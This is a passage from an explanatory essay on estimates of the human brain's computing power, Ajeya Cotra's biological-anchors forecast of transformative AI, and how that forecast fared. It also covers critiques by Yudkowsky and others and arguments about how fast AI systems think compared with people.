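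The best argument for a higher number comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They gave random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of one kind of neuron from the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each and explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. Running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The complexity came mainly from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

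The brain may not need 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network might do. They were also predicting the exact behaviour of a simulated neuron, and nobody has shown that the brain's abilities depend on that much precision. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variation in another detailed neuron model with a network of only two layers. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do every calculation that the supercomputer predicting it can.

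Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would get around this last problem. If a living neuron has the power of a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach one a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher estimates. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

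Another of the advisers, Dario Amodei, gave a reason to expect a neuron's branches to add little computation. A neuron receives most of its signals through branching fibers called dendrites. Each branch may do more than add up its inputs, for example by passing on a signal only when the total is large. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each of these extra steps takes ten. A neuron without branches needs 1,010 FLOP. Giving it ten branches, each with its own extra step, raises this only to 1,120. The dendrites can't have more branchings than inputs, so branching can multiply the total by at most about eleven.

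However, this argument assumes that the program already does an addition for every input at every time step. In Carlsmith's main estimate, it does an addition only when a spike arrives. If the program works that way but has to recalculate the branches every millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could make the total 100 times larger. Dendrites are therefore a large source of uncertainty even if Amodei is right about their structure.

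Carlsmith also cites a 2015 estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers. Dettmers likewise treats a neuron as something like a small deep network, so the match with Beniaguev and colleagues is not independent confirmation. Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of its neurons. There are reports that some of the very few people with no cerebellum are only mildly impaired, though other researchers dispute this. If the reports are right, nearly all of the computation behind human intelligence is unlikely to happen there. But some tasks, such as surgery or calligraphy, may well depend on the cerebellum, and an estimate for everything a brain can do has to include them.

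### Learning, other cells and the wrong level of detail

Brains also learn, and nobody knows how they do it. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which does not change the range. Two reasons support this allowance, though neither is decisive. The standard way of training artificial networks, which works backwards from an error to adjust each weight, only about doubles the computation needed to run the network once. And more than half of the energy used by the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, goes to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording has suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting the channels in its membranes, which are much more numerous than synapses. If so, learning could take far more computation.

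Other kinds of signalling seem less likely to change the estimate. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, though people used to think it had ten times as many, and one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Some chemical messengers spread slowly to whole groups of cells, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for these processes, mainly because most neuroscientists treat them as secondary, but he acknowledges that this view may owe more to old assumptions and limited instruments than to good evidence.

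The whole method could also use the wrong level of detail. Suppose you applied it to a V100 chip without knowing how the chip worked. You would find about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. If you counted one FLOP per transistor per tick, you would conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip does 10^14 FLOP/s, so your estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

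A program might not have to imitate each of the brain's neurons separately, because recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. But someone who doesn't understand how a system works could pick a level of detail that leaves out something essential. Carlsmith finds the arguments for numbers below the range more convincing than those for numbers above it.

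### Scaling up from vision

The "functional" method avoids some of these questions by starting from what a part of the brain does. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, is a good candidate because researchers can control the light that enters it and record the signals that about a million ganglion cells send to the brain along the optic nerve.

Moravec assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion. In his experience of programming robots to see, each detection took about 100 calculations, and people can tell apart about ten images a second. This gives:

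10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than he assumed. For example, it anticipates where a moving object is going, responds when an expected flash doesn't come, and adapts to huge changes in brightness.

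More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict when ganglion cells will fire, using cells from primates (Batty et al. 2017) and salamanders (Maheswaranathan et al. 2019). Carlsmith calculates that networks like these would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model a human retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. One reason for the gap is that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's job, as he understood it, while the networks predict the output of individual cells.

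The network figures also depend heavily on how many cells are assumed to share a network. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Nearly all of that computation is the same whichever cell it predicts, so covering 2,500 cells takes only slightly more, and the average per cell falls to about 10^7 FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses this lower figure but is unsure how many cells to assume. With a separate network for every cell, the estimate for the retina would be about 2,000 times higher.

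You can scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by comparing their mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Depending on the measure, the brain is equivalent to 1,000 to 1,000,000 retinas. Moravec's figure then becomes 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second, and the network figures become 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the higher numbers as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low. They may well be inflated, because programs that recognise objects in much larger colour images use about as many FLOP/s as the salamander network does on small black-and-white ones.

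Another estimate starts from those image-recognition programs. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes on similar work, and how much larger the program would have to be to recognise things as well as people do. Carlsmith's middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a program 100 times larger, which would need 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing that by the share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

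Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up" and doubts that the question behind them always makes sense. It is like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. An AI system that does a whole job largely avoids this problem. If someone counted the FLOP/s that AxiomProver used on the eight Putnam problems it solved before the exam ended, we would know an amount of computing power sufficient to solve them, without guessing which part of a student's brain the system replaced.

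### Energy and communication

The energy method tries to put a ceiling on the answer. Physics sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, on the heat that a computer gives off when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least as many bits as one of the numbers contains. With 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer running on the brain's energy could therefore do about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current designs erase about 512 bits when multiplying two such numbers, which would lower this to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

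This would be a strict ceiling if the brain worked by doing ordinary FLOP, but nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith adapts the bridge example to show why this matters. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough if the bridge is brick, but they may not be if it is steel, because steel may need much less mortar to do the same work. Similarly, the brain might do a lot of useful computation while erasing few bits. In theory, any computation can be done this way with a manageable amount of extra time and memory.

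A better reason to think the brain needs less than 10^21 FLOP/s is that its parts don't seem to be anywhere near the physical limit. A single spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, and it carries very little information. This argument is based on what we know about neurons, and it would be a good one even without Landauer's principle. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed were confident that the true figure is far below 10^21 FLOP/s, though not all of them agreed.

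The communication method assumes that computing power and communication are worth having only in proportion to each other, because a fast processor is wasted without data and fast connections are little use if nothing processes what they carry. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives two examples but checked neither. In one, the research group AI Impacts used a measure of how many links in a network a computer can follow per second. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, and applying this ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

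The AI Impacts estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic estimate, because it also starts by multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate. It then uses 500 to 600 FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. The larger multiplier comes from how engineers balance computing and communication in supercomputers, and evolution may have produced a different balance. In the other example, Christiano roughly estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than a V100's, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, so the method can't yet narrow the range much.

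### How far the numbers go

Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives a less than 10% chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These probabilities are the judgement of one person, a philosopher by training, who warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers.

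The many earlier estimates add little independent support. Carlsmith lists nine, published between 1989 and 2017, that range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. All of them multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so a flaw in that method would affect all of them.

The estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is for one way of copying neurons, and an AI that doesn't copy them may need less. The estimate therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is out of reach, even if no affordable computer is that fast.

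A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would still need the right software to be as intelligent as a person, and training that software takes data as well as computation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games against itself during training. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a human-level system years before anyone had the money or data to train one. Carlsmith left the cost of training to a colleague at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, who used the brain estimates as one input to a forecast.

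## Forecasts that turn brain estimates into dates

Forecasters can combine an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer speed to predict the year when computers will match the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used an earlier version of his argument from the retina to estimate the brain's power at 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 2001 and arrived at 2023, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, as supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, but nothing close to human-level AI existed by 2010.

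The method leaves out training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished system. A bad estimate of the brain doesn't explain the failure, because computers were improving so fast that a hundredfold error would have moved the date by only about seven years. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) has a fictional Moravec make this point. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a hundred times Moravec's, so it would have pointed to about 2017, which was also wrong.

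### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), tries to bring training back into the estimate. It asks when somebody will be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra has in mind economic growth of around 30% a year instead of 3%. She estimates how much training compute, the total FLOP used in training, such a system would have needed with the methods of 2020. Then she projects how fast methods will improve, chip prices will fall and budgets will grow, and finds the year in which somebody could afford the training.

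For the training compute she has six different estimates, which she calls biological anchors. Three of them imagine an ordinary neural network scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and allows the network ten times as much, because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterpart. The training compute is then:

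FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

A second of experience here means the amount of material a person would get through in a second, however long the computer takes to process it. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra counts as about 100 billion seconds, or 100 human lifetimes, of reading. Cotra assumes a network with about 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and assumes that the number of training examples grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

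Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty is the length of each training example. This depends on what she calls the horizon, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. In Alexander's examples, a slot machine player learns the result in a second, while someone starting a company might wait ten years. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback on every word. If skills learned this way carry over to long projects, training takes relatively little computation, but if a model has to practise year-long projects from beginning to end, every example takes millions of times more. Cotra couldn't tell which was right, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

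Her other anchors skip some of these steps. For one, she multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds, about 32 years, that a person takes to become fully productive, which gives 10^24 FLOP. That is only ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, so if 10^24 FLOP had been enough, some company would surely have made a fortune from it already. Because machines also need far more data than children do, Cotra multiplies this anchor by about a thousand. She then rules out amounts of computation that companies had already tried, and still gives the anchor little weight. For another anchor, she assumes that the network needs only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but has to learn over horizons of years.

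The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons appeared. Cotra assumes that for most of this time the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

(Later accounts sometimes give 10^43 or 10^45 for this anchor, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.)

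| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
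| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems so far | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements of how plausible each anchor is. They add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumes nobody will build transformative AI this century.

The evolution anchor may be too low to serve as a ceiling on the computation needed, even though evolution did produce us. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so a computer that reran evolution might have to simulate much more than neurons. The essay assumes one calculation per second for every atom involved and reports a total of 10^70 calculations, though its own inputs multiply to about 10^60, which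 is still far too many to be feasible. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe could raise the requirement further, because evolution may have needed luck that a rerun wouldn't have.

Engineers don't have to rerun evolution, though. Cotra points out that training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's animals performed in one second of evolutionary history. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. 10^41 FLOP may well be plenty, because engineers have done better than evolution on other tasks, but the anchor itself doesn't establish that.

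### From training compute to a year

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. At that price, the computation in the medium-horizon anchor would cost $3 × 10^17, roughly 15,000 times what the United States economy produces in a year. Cotra expects three trends to close the gap.

The largest factor is spending. Cotra starts from about $1 million, the cost of the most expensive training run by 2020, and assumes that spending rises to $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US GDP (about $200 billion a year in 2020), and grows with the economy from there. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of GDP at its height. Cotra also assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress halves the FLOP needed for a given result every two to three years, with limits on how far each can fall.

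*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates that over 30 years, higher spending contributes a factor of about 10^6, and lower prices and better algorithms about 10^3.5 each, which multiply to 10^13. The biggest budget of 2020 bought about 10^23 FLOP, so the biggest budget of 2050 should do the work of about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the medians of four anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, but less than the medians of the long horizon and evolution anchors. Each anchor has a wide spread around its median. Combining them, Cotra gets a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by about 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

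### Does the brain constrain the machine?

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast AI from estimates of the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he writes, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their energy only because we don't know how either uses computation.

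He had the same complaint about Moravec. When AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and knew almost nothing about the other two. Alexander illustrates the problem with a Victorian who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once they are as big as the moon. The Victorian starts from the 200-metre *Great Eastern* of 1858 and assumes that ships will keep doubling in length about every 18 years. Using a diameter for the moon that is ten times too small, he predicts spaceships in 2052.

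The comparisons with watts and ships aren't entirely fair. Making a ship longer does nothing to get it into space, whereas giving a neural network more computation generally makes it more capable. So for machines, computing power is connected to ability, which is what Bartha would ask for. But this doesn't establish how much thinking a machine gets out of each FLOP compared with a brain. Cotra's factor of ten is a guess from other technologies, and in the comparison she draws on, human-made devices used from ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

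Yudkowsky also doubts that steady algorithmic progress can stand in for new ideas. If the FLOP needed for a fixed task halve every two to three years, AI methods became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Methods from before the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using 50 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false. He expected researchers to reach human-level AI by a route Cotra hadn't imagined, and probably sooner than she forecast.

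In defense of the forecast, Carl Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few, so computing power probably explains more of the progress. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to try them. Mark Xu added that each method works well only over a certain range of computing power, and that a new one helps mainly by letting performance keep rising beyond the point where the old one flattened.

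Paul Christiano used chess to compare the gains from hardware and software. With a modern program, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore looks more important than software for reaching the 1995 standard cheaply, but software looks more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because no realistic amount of hardware would get the old program there. The example only partly answers Yudkowsky. It also shows that the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on whether you pick an old standard or a new one, which turned out to matter a great deal for Cotra.

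Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made. He agrees that the method has most of the specific weaknesses people have found in it, but argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it can still narrow the range of dates worth taking seriously. This is a sensible way to use a forecast with inputs this rough, and the anchors do make it hard to defend the view that transformative AI is several centuries away. They were less useful for judging how soon it could arrive. Cotra gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and many forecasters now think it could well arrive by then.

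Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's median forecast, 32 years away, was close to what Platt's law predicts. The law is an old joke that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Matthew Barnett tested it on a collection of past forecasts and found that it fitted badly. The median forecast was 25 years ahead when he left out all predictions later than 2100, but he called that choice arbitrary, so this isn't much of a case against Cotra. Since then, the expected date has moved closer instead of staying thirty years away.

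### A long model can rest on a short one

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on any view about brains. Even in a model with dozens of inputs, only one or two may determine the answer. Nostalgebraist thought the one that mattered here was Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. If computation keeps getting cheaper forever, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, so the anchors hardly matter.

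This isn't quite right on Cotra's own numbers, because falling prices account for only about a quarter of the 13 orders of magnitude she expects by 2050. Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly from one paper about image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on the other three main parts. Nostalgebraist praised her for saying so but complained, almost in passing, that she had "spent time on the wrong things," a criticism Alexander (2026) quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*.

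Cotra cites Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 to the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The best method of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also mentions similar results for software that solves optimisation problems, and a survey of six other fields that she had not examined in detail. She assumed slower progress than the classifiers showed, for reasons that sounded sensible. Researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet, and building one might require progress on several problems at once.

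### How the forecast fared

By February 2026, when Alexander looked back at the forecast, a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The error was mostly in the growth of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast's inputs with data from Epoch AI.

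| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power per training run | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(Alexander gives the other expected figures, and 2.8 is calculated from them.) Cotra forecast spending and chips well. The 2020 prediction that companies would soon spend a billion dollars on a single training run must have looked reckless at the time, but it was about right. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though this covers everything the company does, not a single training run. Cotra's model did not include companies running their chips for longer on each model, which explains some of the remaining difference in physical computing power.

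Cotra's biggest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that the FLOP needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but a gain of 3.0 times a year means that they halve in under eight months. Her decision to adjust the classifier result downwards explains less than a third of this error. The rest came from the study itself, which measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a standard from 2012. Later research found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The same problem arose with Christiano's chess programs.

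In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor to Cotra's forecast, a model by Tom Davidson in which AI speeds up AI research as it takes over parts of the work. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them. The feedback from AI research moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, but Davidson's growth rates, like Cotra's, were too low. Alexander reports that Crox's corrected version gives about 2030, and he attributes the change to the corrected growth rates.

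Crox changed both the growth rate and the estimate of how much computation full automation needs. The faster growth by itself moved full automation of the economy from 2040, the date he gives for the original model, to late 2034. He also judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, a figure he admits is hard to ground in data. This lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and by itself it moved the date to 2032. In Crox's version, the compute estimate therefore made at least as much difference as the growth rate, so it is only partly true that one bad parameter ruined an otherwise excellent forecast.

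Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, although no new approach has replaced deep learning as he expected. He had allowed for this, because he thought AI would come before the 2050s either if deep learning produced results quickly, as it has so far, or if researchers found something better by then.

### What a wrong growth rate costs

To see why the growth rate has so much influence, suppose that effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Then:

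years needed = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log10(growth factor per year)

Alexander estimates that human-level AI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the AI of 2020, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, closing the gap takes about 22 years from 2020, which would be 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, closing the gap takes about 12 years, which would be 2032. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because in her model spending grows more slowly after 2025 and eventually reaches a ceiling.) With the classifier study's rate unadjusted, effective compute would have grown by a factor of about 4.7 a year, and closing the gap would have taken 18 years.

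Changing the brain estimate by a factor of ten changes the training compute for the neural network anchors by a factor of about 100, because a bigger network needs more examples and more computation for each one. Here is how far various changes move the date.

| Change | Orders of magnitude of training compute | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate ten times higher | 2 | 4 | 2 |
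| Long horizon instead of short | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^13 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

At Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold error about the brain shifts the forecast by four years, while the error in the growth rate shifted it by ten. An error in the requirement adds a fixed number of years, but the effect of an error in the growth rate increases with the number of orders of magnitude left to cover. If only six orders of magnitude had separated GPT-3 from human-level AI, the same error in the growth rate would have shifted the forecast by five years.

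But nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten. Carlsmith's main range spans four orders of magnitude, and going from one end to the other moves the date by 14 years at Cotra's growth rate, a larger shift than the growth error caused. An input can matter a lot if it is uncertain enough, even when each factor of ten has a small effect.

A sensitivity analysis tests how much a forecast depends on each input by varying that input over its plausible range while holding the others fixed. Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could try this, and in 2022 Alexander did. He cut the spending limit to a tenth of Cotra's, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, changed the weights on the anchors, and sped up algorithmic progress. These changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065, and Alexander concluded that they made little difference.

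In hindsight, the test could hardly have revealed the problem, because Alexander changed everything at once. Faster algorithms made the date earlier, while most of the other changes made it later. The fastest progress he tried halved the computation needed every year and a half. That is about 1.6 times a year, roughly half the rate that Crox later used. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a better criticism about two years after the forecast. He argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had used single values, rather than ranges, for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices. He also guessed, correctly, that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

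A range for algorithmic progress would have helped only if it was wide enough. The evidence came mainly from one study of an easy task, and progress on harder tasks, which there was reason to expect would be slower, turned out to be faster. A range that reflected this uncertainty would have run from almost no improvement to a severalfold improvement each year. Cotra's 10% chance by 2031 would then probably have been quite a bit higher.

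### Were the anchors right, or did they not matter?

Alexander thinks the anchors worked well. The forecast barely changes if you keep only the one he finds most plausible, the medium-horizon anchor (a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days), because the anchors above and below it cancel out. He acknowledges that this might be luck. It is also weak evidence for the anchors, since the medium-horizon anchor was already in the middle of the range and carried the most weight.

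Agreement between the anchors is also weak evidence that their dates are right. In 2022 four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, which Alexander found impressive and a little suspicious. But five of the six use the same estimate of the brain's computing power, and all six use the same projections for spending, prices and algorithms. Those projections turned out to be too slow, which made all six dates too late.

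Alexander also argues that AI's progress on longer tasks has ruled out the short-horizon anchor. In tests by the research organisation METR, models completed tasks that take people hours, and transformative AI will presumably need to handle longer ones. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples it needs in training. She considered the possibility that models would learn mostly from short examples and carry their skills over to longer work. Language models fit that possibility quite well, since they begin by learning to predict the next word and end up doing hours of programming, so the evidence may favour the short-horizon anchor.

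Nobody can fully test the anchors until someone trains a transformative AI and adds up the computation, but a rough check is already possible. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, yet the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so that anchor was probably too low. This check doesn't rule out the other anchors. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year from 2025, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2027 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2030.

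## The argument that AI will think thousands of times faster than people

Cotra's forecast uses the brain to estimate when AI will catch up with people. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that AI will then be far ahead of us, because transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, work so much faster than neurons. As they point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a transistor can switch on and off billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times per second. Suppose it takes 1,000 switches to do the work of one spike. Then:

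10^9 switches per second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 10^6 spikes' worth of work per second

10^6 ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

They conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a human, even on modern hardware. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

The argument assumes that a system with faster parts thinks faster. In brains, the speed of the parts and the speed of thought are only loosely related. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), although our senses take in at least a billion. Nobody has explained why billions of neurons produce so little information per second.

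### Only steps in series count

Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that by 1,000 they mean steps in series, where each step has to wait for the one before. Any number of other transistors can work in parallel without adding to the time. They aren't describing a full simulation of a neuron, which would probably take far more than 1,000 transistor operations, because a neuron has thousands of synapses and a circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors.

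For example, adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs takes 999 additions. A single adder has to do them one after another, but 500 adders can add the inputs in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Even if each round took eight ticks of the chip's clock, the whole sum would take only 80 ticks.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the work that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if this work took well over 1,000 switches in series, because biology tends to do things in parallel. Their guess seems reasonable, but nobody has designed such a circuit.

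### Erdil's calculation

Existing AI systems work nothing like such a circuit. Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that we can learn very little about how fast an AI thinks from its chip's clock, which ticks a billion times per second, because nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, introduced in 2020, fetching data takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest.

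A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies a list of numbers by a large grid of weights. Because of the various delays, an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for any matrix multiplication, which is over 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model of the time had around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication needed the result of the one before:

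200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 tokens per second, which Erdil describes as not too far from human reading speed.

One commenter objected that a single spike isn't a useful piece of thought either, so perhaps the comparison is fair after all. Erdil replied that this was a reason to drop it. Another commenter's figures allow a better one. A person takes about 300 milliseconds to respond to an event, and roughly 200 of those remain for the brain after subtracting the time that signals spend travelling from the eye and to the limbs. At 1,000 steps per second, the brain can fit in about 200 steps, as many as the multiplications in Erdil's model. The model takes 20 milliseconds over them, so it is ten times as fast. (The steps do different work, so this is only a rough guide.)

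### One chain of thought or many

Erdil's limit applies to tokens generated one after another. A language model generates each token from all the earlier ones, so it can't start on a token until it has finished the one before. But a chip can work on many people's requests at once, so its total output can be far higher than 50 tokens per second.

In an example from Steinhardt (2022), *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, a small network on an A100 takes about 330 microseconds to process one input, and the chip spends nearly all of that time reading weights from memory. Processing 256 inputs together takes about 400 microseconds, because the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. The chip then does about 200 times as much work per second, but each answer takes slightly longer.

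Erdil thinks total work is the better measure of how fast AI thinks. He assumes the brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as that of an H100, the successor to the A100. The leading models of 2024 needed 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, so 10^15 FLOP/s could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which those models thought faster than people.

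The argument goes too far, because a brain can't use its computing power to run a language model, and you can't tell how long a problem will take from the total work alone. A hundred mathematicians can do a hundred times as much work as one, but if each idea in a proof depends on the last, they may not finish it much sooner.

### The reply from power density

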